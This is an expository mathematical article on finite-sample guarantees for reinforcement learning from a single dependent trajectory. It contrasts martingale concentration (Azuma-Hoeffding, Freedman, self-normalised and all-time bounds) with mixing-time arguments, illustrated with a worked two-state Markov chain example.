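# Martingale and mixing-time bounds for reinforcement learning from dependent data

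## Learning from one dependent trajectory

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Its samples are seldom independent. For example, a robot's position depends on where it was a moment ago, and often the robot moved there because of something it had already learned. But the textbook answers to how much data a statistical method needs assume independent samples, such as replies from a thousand people called at random.

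Mathematicians handle such data in two main ways. Martingale arguments compare each observation with its expected value given all earlier observations. Mixing-time arguments compare an average over the whole record with its long-run value, and add a term for the time the process takes to lose the influence of its starting point. The two control different kinds of error, and confusing them can easily lead to overstating how much dependence hinders learning.

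### From decisions to a Markov chain

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out for finitely many states and actions. At each time step $t$, an agent (the program making the decisions) observes the current state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. That probability depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. The resulting record $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ is a trajectory.

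A policy's value function is its expected total reward from each starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much less later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted sum cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. Theorists call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon.

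A learner with a simulator can request independent next states from any state and action, so dependence hardly arises. Chen and colleagues treat this as the idealised case. An online learner sees only the states its own actions lead to, so its data are adaptively sampled, meaning that what it observes next depends on what it observed before. An offline learner gets a fixed log that another rule, the behaviour policy, produced.

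If the policy is fixed, averaging the transition probabilities over its actions leaves a Markov chain on the states alone, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018) begin with this reduction in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* and omit actions from their notation. Even a very small chain can show most of the effects of dependence.

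### A chain that seldom switches

A chain with two states, 0 and 1, switches state with probability $p=0.01$ at each step. Each visit to a state lasts 100 steps on average, so a thousand observations contain only about ten switches.

A stationary distribution $\mu$ is one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged. In a finite chain that can get from every state to every other, $\mu(s)$ is also the long-run share of time in state $s$. By symmetry it is one half for each state here. To see how fast the chain approaches it, let $q_t$ be the probability of being in state 0 at time $t$. Then $q_{t+1}=0.99\,q_t+0.01\,(1-q_t)$, and subtracting one half from both sides gives

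$$q_{t+1}-\tfrac12=0.98\,\big(q_t-\tfrac12\big).$$

The factor $0.98=1-2p$ is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix (the first is always 1).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. With two states it is $|q_t-\tfrac12|$, so a chain that starts in state 0 is at distance $0.5\times0.98^t$ from stationarity after $t$ steps. The mixing time is the number of steps until this distance is at most 1/4 from any starting state. The distance is 0.2516 after 34 steps and 0.2465 after 35, so the mixing time is 35. The threshold of 1/4 is a convention. Each further 35 steps roughly halves the distance, and 194 steps bring it down to 0.01.

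Successive states remain dependent even after the mixing time has passed. If a fair coin toss decides the starting state, the chain is exactly stationary from the beginning, yet each state still matches the one before it 99 times in 100. Long-run averages can also converge without mixing. With $p=1$ the chain alternates between its two states and spends half its time in each, but it never mixes, because the starting state determines every later state.

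Suppose a learner watches the chain with $p=0.01$ without knowing how it works, and must estimate the probability of a switch from state 0 and the share of time the chain spends in state 1. The true values are 0.01 and 0.5.

Both questions matter for reinforcement learning. Let state 1 pay a reward of 1 per step and state 0 nothing. The long-run average reward is then the answer to the share question. The discounted value function follows instead from the switch probabilities, through the equations

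$$V(0)=\gamma\,[0.99\,V(0)+0.01\,V(1)],\qquad V(1)=1+\gamma\,[0.01\,V(0)+0.99\,V(1)],$$

which for $\gamma=0.9$ give $V(0)\approx0.76$ and $V(1)\approx9.24$.

Imagine that the learner starts in state 0 and sees 100 transitions. With probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%, none of them is a switch. The natural estimate of the switch probability is then 0, which misses by 0.01. The natural estimate of the share is also 0, which misses by 0.5. (In relative terms both estimates are off by 100%, which is a reason to check how a theorem measures error before setting it beside another one.)

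The learner could estimate the share of time spent in state 1 from the switch probabilities. If the chain leaves state 0 with probability $a$ and state 1 with probability $b$, that share is $a/(a+b)$. This doesn't make the problem easier, because the share depends on the ratio of two small numbers, so a small error in either can change it substantially. When $a = b = 0.01$, overestimating $a$ by 0.005 moves the estimated share from 0.5 to 0.6.

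### Finite-sample guarantees

A finite-sample guarantee for an estimate $\hat\theta_T$ of an unknown quantity $\theta$ has the form

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\theta_T-\theta|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge1-\delta\qquad\text{for every }T\ge T_0(\varepsilon,\delta),$$

with an explicit expression for $T_0$. Here $T$ is the number of samples, $\varepsilon$ the error one will tolerate and $\delta$ the chance of failure one will tolerate. The number of samples that such a guarantee requires is the sample complexity, and Chen and colleagues use it as their main measure of performance.

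Convergence in the limit does not tell us how large $T_0$ must be. The fraction of time in state 1 tends to one half as $T$ grows, whether $p$ is 0.01 or one in a million. But when $p$ is one in a million, the chain has a 99.9% chance of not having moved after a thousand steps. Any valid $T_0$ for this fraction therefore has to depend on $p$, or on a proxy for it such as the mixing time.

In reinforcement learning, limit theorems came before finite-sample bounds. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy established precise conditions under which temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating value functions, converges when the estimate is a linear function of given features. Two decades later Bhandari and colleagues still described how much data the method needs as a largely open question. Chen and colleagues point out another weakness of limit theory, which is that it lets the sample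 grow while the number of states and the horizon stay fixed, even though these quantities are often what make modern applications difficult.

They also criticize the earlier finite-sample results, many of which were sharp only beyond an enormous sample size. This threshold is called the bound's burn-in, and the part of the bound that dominates beyond it is the leading term. A mixing time in the burn-in adds a one-time sample requirement, while a mixing time in the leading term multiplies the number of samples needed for every further gain in accuracy.

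### Transition noise and visitation fluctuation

Where the mixing time turns up depends on the kind of error, and sorting the kinds takes some bookkeeping about what the learner knows and when. The filtration $\mathcal F_t$ is the growing record of everything observed up to time $t$; for the two-state chain it is $s_0,\dots,s_t$. Random terms $X_1,X_2,\dots$ form a martingale difference sequence if the record up to $t+1$ determines $X_{t+1}$ and

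$$\mathbb{E}[X_{t+1}\mid\mathcal F_t]=0.$$

The terms of a martingale difference sequence need not be independent. The spread of the next term can depend on the past in any way, as long as the term's expected value given the past is zero.

For example, we can give each step of the chain from state 0 a score of 0.99 if the chain switches and −0.01 if it stays, and give every step from state 1 a score of zero. From state 0 the expected score is $0.01\times0.99-0.99\times0.01=0$, so the scores are martingale differences. Whether a step counts is predictable, meaning that it is known from the past observations before the next one arrives. In contrast, the deviation of the next state from its long-run average, $s_{t+1}-\tfrac12$, has expected value 0.49 when the chain is in state 1, so these deviations are not martingale differences.

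The two kinds of term appear together in almost every average along a trajectory. Let $g(s_t,s_{t+1})$ be any quantity that depends on a transition, let $\bar g(s)=\mathbb{E}[g(s_t,s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s]$ be its expected value from state $s$, and let $\mu(\bar g)=\sum_s\mu(s)\,\bar g(s)$ be its stationary mean. Adding and subtracting $\bar g(s_t)$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}g(s_t,s_{t+1})-\mu(\bar g)=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[g(s_t,s_{t+1})-\bar g(s_t)\big]}_{\text{transition noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\bar g(s_t)-\mu(\bar g)\big]}_{\text{visitation fluctuation}}.$$

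The transition noise is an average of martingale differences, because under the Markov property the expected value given $s_t$ is the same as the expected value given the whole history. Azuma's inequality bounds such averages without reference to mixing. The visitation fluctuation measures how far the proportion of visits to each state departs from its long-run value. Bounding it requires an inequality for Markov chains, which depends on the mixing time.

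The two questions about the chain sit at opposite ends of this split. For the switch question, let $N_0$ be the number of visits to state 0 and $N_{01}$ the number of those visits that end in a switch. The estimate is $N_{01}/N_0$, and its error is

$$\frac{N_{01}}{N_0}-p=\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf 1\{s_t=0\}\big(\mathbf 1\{s_{t+1}=1\}-p\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The sum consists of exactly the scores from the example above. It is all transition noise, with no visitation fluctuation whatever. The pattern of visits matters only through the denominator: the chain has to reach state 0 often enough.

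The $N_0$ visits can't be treated as $N_0$ independent tosses of a biased coin, because $N_0$ itself depends on the outcomes of the tosses. For example, if the chain spends an entire run in state 0, at most one switch can have occurred. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, get around this with a construction from Billingsley. Each state has its own infinite list of independent next-state draws, and each visit to the state uses the next draw on its list. The trajectory has the same distribution as before, and the estimate for state 0 becomes the average of the first $N_0$ entries on one list. It is then enough to control that average for all plausible values of $N_0$ simultaneously.

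For the share question, $g(s_t,s_{t+1})=\mathbf 1\{s_t=1\}$ depends only on the current state. Therefore $\bar g=g$, the transition noise is zero, and all of the error comes from fluctuation in how often the trajectory visits state 1.

Results for general chains show the same contrast. Wolfer and Kontorovich estimate all the transition probabilities of a chain with $d$ states from one trajectory, measuring error as the sum of absolute errors in the worst row of the transition matrix. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a sufficient length is

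$$\max\Big\{\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2\mu_{\min}},\;\frac{1}{\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}\,\mu_{\min}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest stationary probability, a common summary of coverage (how often the data visit each state), and $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ is the pseudo-spectral gap, a number that is small when the chain mixes slowly. Slow mixing affects only the burn-in. They also prove a lower bound with the same leading term $d/(\varepsilon^2\mu_{\min})$, so no hidden mixing factor is missing from it. For estimating $\mu_{\min}$ itself, which is a share question, *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) gives the required length, to relative error $\varepsilon$, as

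$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}\,\mu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

again up to logarithmic factors, and in the worst case no method does better. Now the gap multiplies the $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error takes four times as many steps in both problems, but for the share question a slowly mixing chain makes every one of those fourfold increases more expensive.

Rewards usually produce both kinds of error. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) give an example with two states, where a fair coin picks the next state whatever the agent does. One action pays 2 in one state and 10 in the other. The second action pays 4 and 8, plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Both average 6 per step. Always taking the first action gives a per-step variance of 16, all of it from the changing state, while always taking the second gives a variance of 4 from the changing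 state and $\sigma^2$ from the noise. Vadori and colleagues wanted a measure of risk that penalises only the noise, so they split the total reward into a martingale and a predictable part. They centre the predictable part on the expected reward from the starting state. The identity above centres on the stationary mean, so its visitation fluctuation includes any bias from an unrepresentative start.

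The boundary between the two parts is not fixed. For the share question, one could count the state after each transition, $\mathbf 1\{s_{t+1}=1\}$, instead of the state before it. Over $T$ steps this changes the average by at most $1/T$, but it introduces transition noise and shrinks the visitation fluctuation to 0.98 times its former size. The two parts are also correlated, because a surprise switch into state 1 adds to the transition noise and is usually followed by a long stay there. A proof therefore can't just add the two variances, though it can bound each part separately and add the bounds. Repeating the shift leads, in the limit, to the Poisson equation, whose solution turns the whole Markov-chain sum into a martingale plus a small remainder. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) traces this decomposition to work by Gordin in 1969.

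The argument so far assumes a fixed policy. If the policy changes as the agent learns, the transition noise is still a martingale average when expected values are taken given the current state and action, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on why the agent chose it. The visitation fluctuation is harder to bound, because there may no longer be one stationary distribution to measure it against. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) addresses both terms in Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and, in its online form, uses the current estimates to choose actions. The analysis requires only that the martingale noise be bounded and have a conditional mean of zero. To handle the Markov noise, it also needs limits on how fast the transition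 probabilities drift from step to step and on how sharply they respond to the estimates, and it has to let the mixing time grow without bound as exploration dies away.

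## How martingale concentration handles adaptively chosen data

The usual proof that an average of independent terms stays near its mean uses independence in only one step. That step also works for martingale differences, so the proof covers a learner that chooses each action based on everything it has seen, although it controls only transition noise.

### The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be martingale differences, meaning $\mathbb{E}[X_k\mid\mathcal F_{k-1}]=0$, and suppose $|X_k|\le B_k$ for constants $B_k$. Let $Y_n=X_1+\dots+X_n$. The proof uses $e^{\lambda Y_n}$ for some $\lambda>0$, because the exponential turns a sum into a product.

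It starts with one term. The exponential curve is convex, so between $-B_k$ and $B_k$ it lies below the straight line through its endpoints:

$$e^{\lambda x}\le\frac{B_k+x}{2B_k}\,e^{\lambda B_k}+\frac{B_k-x}{2B_k}\,e^{-\lambda B_k}.$$

Now put $x=X_k$ and take the expected value given $\mathcal F_{k-1}$. The terms in $X_k$ vanish, because the conditional mean is zero. What remains is the average of $e^{\lambda B_k}$ and $e^{-\lambda B_k}$, and comparing power series shows that this is at most $e^{\lambda^2B_k^2/2}$. Hence

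$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_k}\mid\mathcal F_{k-1}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2B_k^2/2}.$$

The next step is the one where independence would come in. For independent terms, the expected value of the product $e^{\lambda X_1}\cdots e^{\lambda X_n}$ is the product of the expected values. Martingale differences don't allow that, but one can remove the last term on its own. Given the record up to $n-1$, the partial sum $Y_{n-1}$ is a known number, and so

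$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Y_n}\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda Y_{n-1}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_n}\mid\mathcal F_{n-1}\big]\Big]\le e^{\lambda^2B_n^2/2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda Y_{n-1}}\big].$$

Working back to the first term in the same way gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Y_n}]\le\exp\big(\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_kB_k^2\big)$, exactly the bound that independent terms would give.

The last step is Markov's inequality: a nonnegative random quantity exceeds $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. Applied to $e^{\lambda Y_n}$ with $c=e^{\lambda x}$, and with the best choice $\lambda=x/\sum_kB_k^2$, it gives

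$$\Pr(Y_n\ge x)\le\exp\Big(-\frac{x^2}{2\sum_kB_k^2}\Big).$$

The same argument applies to $-Y_n$, so $|Y_n|\le\sqrt{2\sum_kB_k^2\log(2/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Chen and colleagues state the result in this form. A slightly better version allows asymmetric ranges. If $X_k$ lies in an interval of length $c_k$ with predictable endpoints, the exponent becomes $-2x^2/\sum_kc_k^2$.

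It is not enough for each term to have an unconditional mean of zero. If a single fair coin toss sets every $X_k$ to $+1$ for heads or $-1$ for tails, each term has mean zero, but the sum of $n$ terms is always $n$ or $-n$. The first term determines the rest, so their conditional means given the past are not zero.

### Freedman's inequality and the switch probability

The first question about the two-state chain was how often it switches out of state 0. Suppose for now that the learner stops at its 5,000th visit to state 0, which takes about 10,000 steps. Each visit contributes a score of 0.99 or −0.01, with conditional variance $0.01\times0.99=0.0099$. For martingale differences the cross terms in the variance vanish, since for $j<k$

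$$\mathbb{E}[X_jX_k]=\mathbb{E}\big[X_j\,\mathbb{E}[X_k\mid\mathcal F_{k-1}]\big]=0.$$

The variance of the summed scores is thus $5{,}000\times0.0099=49.5$, and the standard error of the estimated switch probability is $\sqrt{49.5}/5{,}000\approx0.0014$, the same as for 5,000 independent tosses. Dividing the 5,000 visits by the mixing time of 35 first, as a precaution, would give a standard error of 0.0083, which is nearly six times too large.

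Azuma–Hoeffding does badly here, for a different reason. Even the version for asymmetric ranges gives a 95% margin of 0.019, which is larger than the probability being estimated. The inequality uses only the fact that each score has a range of 1, which allows a variance of up to 1/4. The actual variance is about 1/25 of that maximum.

Freedman's inequality, from 1975, uses the variance. Let $W_n=\sum_{k\le n}\mathbb{E}[X_k^2\mid\mathcal F_{k-1}]$ be the predictable variance, which adds up how variable each term looked just before it arrived. Suppose $X_k\le B$, and fix a variance level $v$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

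$$Y_n\le\sqrt{2v\log(1/\delta)}+\frac B3\log(1/\delta)\qquad\text{for every }n\text{ with }W_n\le v.$$

The first part is what one would expect of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The second part allows for rare large terms, and matters mainly when $v$ is small. Janz (2026), in *Self-normalised Bennett inequalities for Hilbert-valued martingales*, quotes the original inequality in a slightly sharper form, from which this one follows. The proof differs from the one above only in the bound for a single term. With $B=1$ that bound becomes

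$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X_k}\mid\mathcal F_{k-1}\big]\le\exp\Big((e^\lambda-1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[X_k^2\mid\mathcal F_{k-1}]\Big).$$

For the 5,000 visits, applying Freedman's inequality once in each direction gives a 95% margin of 0.0041.

Two practical difficulties remain. First, $v$ has to be fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues state a version whose bound uses the realised $W_n$, or $\sigma^2/2^{K}$ if that is larger, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on $W_n$ and $K$ is a chosen whole number. This version has larger constants and replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ with $\log(2K/\delta)$. Second, $W_n$ depends on the probability the learner is trying to find. For independent samples, the standard substitute is the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance observed in the data. For dependent series, *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series with Sample Variance Only* (2025)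 treats a bound with an observable variance as a goal still worth pursuing.

### When the sample size is random

Learners usually stop after a fixed number of steps, so the number of visits depends on the outcomes. This can cause problems, for example when a learner draws a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and draws a second one only if the first was 1.

| Draws | Probability | Sample mean | Sum of (reward − ½) |
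|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The sample mean has expected value $\tfrac18+\tfrac14=0.375$, although the true mean is 0.5. The centred sum still has expected value $-\tfrac14+0+\tfrac14=0$, because the decision to draw again was predictable and the sum is therefore a martingale. The bias comes from dividing by a count that depends on the rewards. A bad first draw is the whole sample, while a good one is averaged with a second draw.

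Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula. In a multi-armed bandit a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, each with its own unknown reward distribution. If $\hat\mu$ is the sample mean of an arm with true mean $\mu$, and $N$ is the number of times the learner has drawn from it, then

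$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

This holds at any stopping time, a stopping rule that uses only past data, as long as $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is positive and finite. In the example, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected count is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125.

The bias can also be upward. If the learner keeps drawing a fair 0/1 reward until the first 1 appears, the sample mean is one over the number of draws, and its expected value is $\log 2\approx0.69$, above the true mean of 0.5. Shin and colleagues show that drawing more often from arms that have done well biases sample means downward, while stopping on good results or choosing the best-looking arm afterwards biases them upward. An analyst who takes the winning arm from an old bandit log may therefore overestimate its mean, even though each arm's sample mean at a fixed time is biased downward.

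The switch estimate $N_{01}/N_0$ is biased upwards, because each switch takes the chain out of state 0 and so reduces the number of later visits counted in $N_0$. For a chain that starts in state 0 and makes two transitions, the estimate is 1 if the first is a switch and ½ if only the second is. Its expected value is therefore $0.01+0.99\times0.01\times\tfrac12\approx0.015$, about 50% above the true value of 0.01. Over 10,000 steps the bias shrinks to roughly 0.0001, which is small compared with the standard error.

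Even when the bias is small, it is not safe to put a random count into an inequality for a fixed count. Chen and colleagues do this when they derive the exploration bonus of a well-known bandit algorithm, by treating the mean of $N_t$ Gaussian rewards as Gaussian with variance $1/N_t$, as if earlier rewards had no influence on $N_t$. Their guarantee still holds with slightly different constants, because they allow a failure probability of only $\delta/T^2$ in each round, and adding that up over at most $T$ possible counts gives at most $\delta/T$.

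That addition, called a union bound, is the simplest repair. The probability that at least one of several bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. In Billingsley's construction, the first $n$ entries on a state's list of draws are independent for every fixed $n$. If the bound for each $n\le T$ is allowed to fail with probability at most $\delta/T$, then all $T$ bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, including the bound for whatever value $N_0$ takes. The logarithm in the bound is then of $2T/\delta$ instead of $2/\delta$. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, it rises from 3.7 to 12.9, and the margin for the switch probability roughly doubles, to 0.0080.

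### Bounds that hold at all times

The other fix is to prove a single bound that covers the sum at every time step simultaneously. The bound then applies no matter when or why the learner stops.

The proof of Azuma–Hoeffding already contains what is needed. Consider

$$G_n=\exp\Big(\lambda Y_n-\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_{k\le n}B_k^2\Big),\qquad G_0=1.$$

The bound on one term shows that, given the past, the expected next value of $G_n$ is at most its current value, which makes $G_n$ a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. If we stop the process when it first reaches $1/\delta$, its expected value is still at most 1, so the bound follows from Markov's inequality.

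For a single $\lambda$ this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all $n$ at once,

$$Y_n\le\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac\lambda2\sum_{k\le n}B_k^2.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $\sum B_k^2$. In 2020, Howard, Ramdas, McAuliffe and Sekhon built a general framework from line-crossing bounds like this one, and *Self-Normalized Inequalities for Time Series* credits them with a systematic way to derive bounds in which the variance process determines the scale.

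A linear boundary is a good bound only near one sample size, which $\lambda$ determines. Averaging $G_n$ over many values of $\lambda$ gives a boundary that works well at every sample size. The average is still a nonnegative supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies, and the new boundary grows roughly like $\sqrt{n\log n}$. Robbins and Siegmund introduced this technique, called the method of mixtures, in 1970.

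Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, compare the two repairs for a learner that counts some observations and skips others. They assume noise no wilder than a standard normal variable, in the sense that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\eta}\mid\text{past}]\le e^{\lambda^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. After $t$ steps with $N$ counted observations, the union bound limits the noise sum to $\sqrt{2N\log(2t/\delta)}$, whereas the mixture limits it to

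$$\sqrt{(1+N)\Big(1+2\log\frac{\sqrt{1+N}}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

For $N=5{,}000$, $t=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, these come to about 360 and 280. The mixture bound also does not depend on $t$, so it stays constant while the learner samples elsewhere. Any bound that holds at all times must grow somewhat faster than $\sqrt N$, because by the law of the iterated logarithm a fair random walk repeatedly reaches heights near $\sqrt{2N\log\log N}$.

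Janz (2026) proves an all-times bound that also uses the variance. Suppose $|X_k|\le1$ and fix any $\rho>0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $n$ satisfies

$$|Y_n|\le\sqrt{W_n+\rho}\,\Big(\sqrt{2\ell_n}+\frac{\ell_n}{3\sqrt\rho}\Big),\qquad \ell_n=\log\frac1\delta+\frac12\log\Big(1+\frac{W_n}{\rho}\Big).$$

The width of the bound depends on the realised variance $W_n$, so $W_n$ needs no upper limit set in advance. The constant $\rho$ tunes the bound to the variance one expects. With $\rho=49.5$, the margin for the switch probability after 5,000 visits is 0.0055. The table lists the 95% margins. Those that use the variance are calculated from its true value, which a learner would have to bound or estimate.

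| Bound | Number of visits | Margin for $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Azuma–Hoeffding | fixed at 5,000 | 0.019 |
| Freedman | fixed at 5,000 | 0.0041 |
| Variance bound plus union bound | any count up to 10,000 | 0.0080 |
| Janz | any count at any time | 0.0055 |

### The self-normalised bound for vectors

Few reinforcement-learning problems have so few states that each can keep its own count. More often the learner describes a situation by a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi_k\in\mathbb{R}^d$, and fits a linear function of it. Observation $k$ is then $\langle\phi_k,\theta_*\rangle+\eta_k$, where $\theta_*$ is the unknown coefficient vector and $\eta_k$ is noise. The error of least squares depends on the vector sum

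$$S_t=\sum_{k=1}^t\eta_k\phi_k.$$

The learner's choice of $\phi_k$ depends on earlier noise. *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) names three earlier papers that contain mistakes because they overlooked this dependence.

Their theorem requires $\phi_k$ to be predictable. The noise must be conditionally $R$-sub-Gaussian, which means that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\eta_k}\mid\mathcal F_{k-1}]\le e^{\lambda^2R^2/2}$ for every real $\lambda$. Normal noise with standard deviation $R$ qualifies, and so does mean-zero noise confined to an interval of length $2R$. Fix a positive definite $d\times d$ matrix $A_0$, the regulariser, and let

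$$A_t=A_0+\sum_{k=1}^t\phi_k\phi_k^\top.$$

This matrix records how much the learner has explored each direction. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t\ge0$ at once,

$$S_t^\top A_t^{-1}S_t\le2R^2\log\bigg(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\det A_t}{\det A_0}}\bigg).$$

The left-hand side is the squared length of $S_t$, measured on a scale that shrinks the directions the learner has explored heavily. This scale comes from the data, hence the name "self-normalised". Visit counts reappear when each feature vector has a 1 for the current state and 0s elsewhere, and $A_0$ is the identity matrix. $A_t$ is then diagonal with entries $1+N_s$, where $N_s$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and the left-hand side is the sum over states of (noise sum)²$/(1+N_s)$.

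The proof is the method of mixtures in $d$ dimensions. Take $R=1$. For a fixed vector $u$, the process $\exp\big(u^\top S_t-\tfrac12u^\top(A_t-A_0)u\big)$ is a supermartingale, for the same reason as before. Averaging over a normally distributed $u$ with mean zero and covariance $A_0^{-1}$ gives, after completing the square,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\det A_0}{\det A_t}}\;\exp\Big(\tfrac12S_t^\top A_t^{-1}S_t\Big).$$

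This average is also a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ it never reaches $1/\delta$. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

The determinants look opaque but grow slowly. If no feature vector is longer than $L$ and $A_0=\rho I$, then $\log(\det A_t/\det A_0)\le d\log\big(1+tL^2/(\rho d)\big)$. For ten features of length at most 1, with $\rho=1$ and $t=10{,}000$, this is about 69. The theorem leads directly to a confidence region for regularised least squares. If $\hat\theta_t$ is the estimate with penalty $\rho\|\theta\|^2$, and $\theta_*$ is no longer than $m$, then for all $t$

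$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta_t-\theta_*)^\top A_t(\hat\theta_t-\theta_*)}\le R\sqrt{2\log\bigg(\frac1\delta\sqrt{\frac{\det A_t}{\det A_0}}\bigg)}+\sqrt\rho\,m.$$

The confidence region is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions the learner has explored well and wide in those it has neglected. In a direction the learner has never tried, the bound is valid but too wide to be useful.

### What the data must satisfy

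All of these results require the noise to have mean zero given the record, which must include the action just taken. This usually holds when the learner chose the action, but it can fail for logs that someone else produced. If a doctor gives a drug mostly to patients who look unwell, and the log leaves out how they looked, the average outcome given the recorded state and action isn't the effect of the drug. The deviations from that effect are no longer martingale differences, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

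The weights must also be predictable, meaning that each is chosen before its outcome is seen. Deleting failed runs from a dataset breaks this rule. In the two-state chain, if we kept only the visits that end in a switch, every remaining score would be 0.99 and the sum would grow without limit.

Finally, these bounds need a condition that controls the size of individual terms. Azuma–Hoeffding uses a bound on the range, Freedman uses the conditional variance as well as a range bound, and the vector theorem uses the sub-Gaussian condition. A reward distribution with very heavy tails can violate all of these conditions, even if its mean is well behaved.

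### Functions fitted to the same data

Reinforcement learning algorithms often break predictability when they estimate the value of an action. To judge an action, an algorithm estimates the expected value of the next state, $\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$, by averaging $V$ over the next states it has observed. If $V$ is a fixed function, the errors are martingale differences. But the algorithm usually replaces $V$ with an estimate $\hat V$ fitted to the same transitions, so $\hat V$ already depends on the next states over which it is averaged.

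Hoeffding's inequality can fail badly when a function is chosen using the same data it is averaged over. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 equally likely states and the learner has tried it ten times. Let $\hat V$ be 1 on every state that turned up and 0 elsewhere. The average of $\hat V$ over the data is 1, but its true expected value is at most 0.01, so the error is always at least 0.99. For a function chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% margin of 0.43.

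The standard remedy is to prove the bound for every function that $\hat V$ could be. There are $2^{1000}$ functions on 1,000 states that take only the values 0 and 1, and a union bound over them adds $1000\log2\approx693$ to the logarithm in Hoeffding's inequality. A margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 184 visits for one fixed function and about 34,800 for all $2^{1000}$ together.

When the class of functions is infinite, the union bound is applied to a cover, which is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of some member. Replacing $\hat V$ by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the data average and the true expected value by at most $\varepsilon$ each. The resulting bound has an extra error of $2\varepsilon$ and depends on the logarithm of the cover's size. For functions on $S$ states with values between 0 and $H$, that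 logarithm is about $S\log(H/\varepsilon)$.

In linear problems, how much covering enlarges the confidence region depends on the number of features. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) studies environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. The value functions that a standard exploring algorithm might fit each depend on a $d\times d$ matrix, so the logarithm of the size of their cover is about $d^2$. For a single fixed function, the squared radius of the confidence region is of order $d$. Adding $d^2$ raises the radius from order $\sqrt d$ to order $d$. Covering arguments are also easy to get wrong, and the paper reports that a 2022 attempt to remove this extra factor had a flaw in its covering argument.

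A tighter analysis splits the fitted function into $V^*+(\hat V-V^*)$, where $V^*$ is the true optimal value function. $V^*$ is unknown but fixed, so ordinary martingale bounds apply to it without a cover. Only the difference needs a cover, and the difference shrinks as learning proceeds. Chen and colleagues use this split in their analysis of tabular exploration. Their bound for the difference still has an extra factor of $S$, the number of states, but in a term that becomes negligible in long runs.

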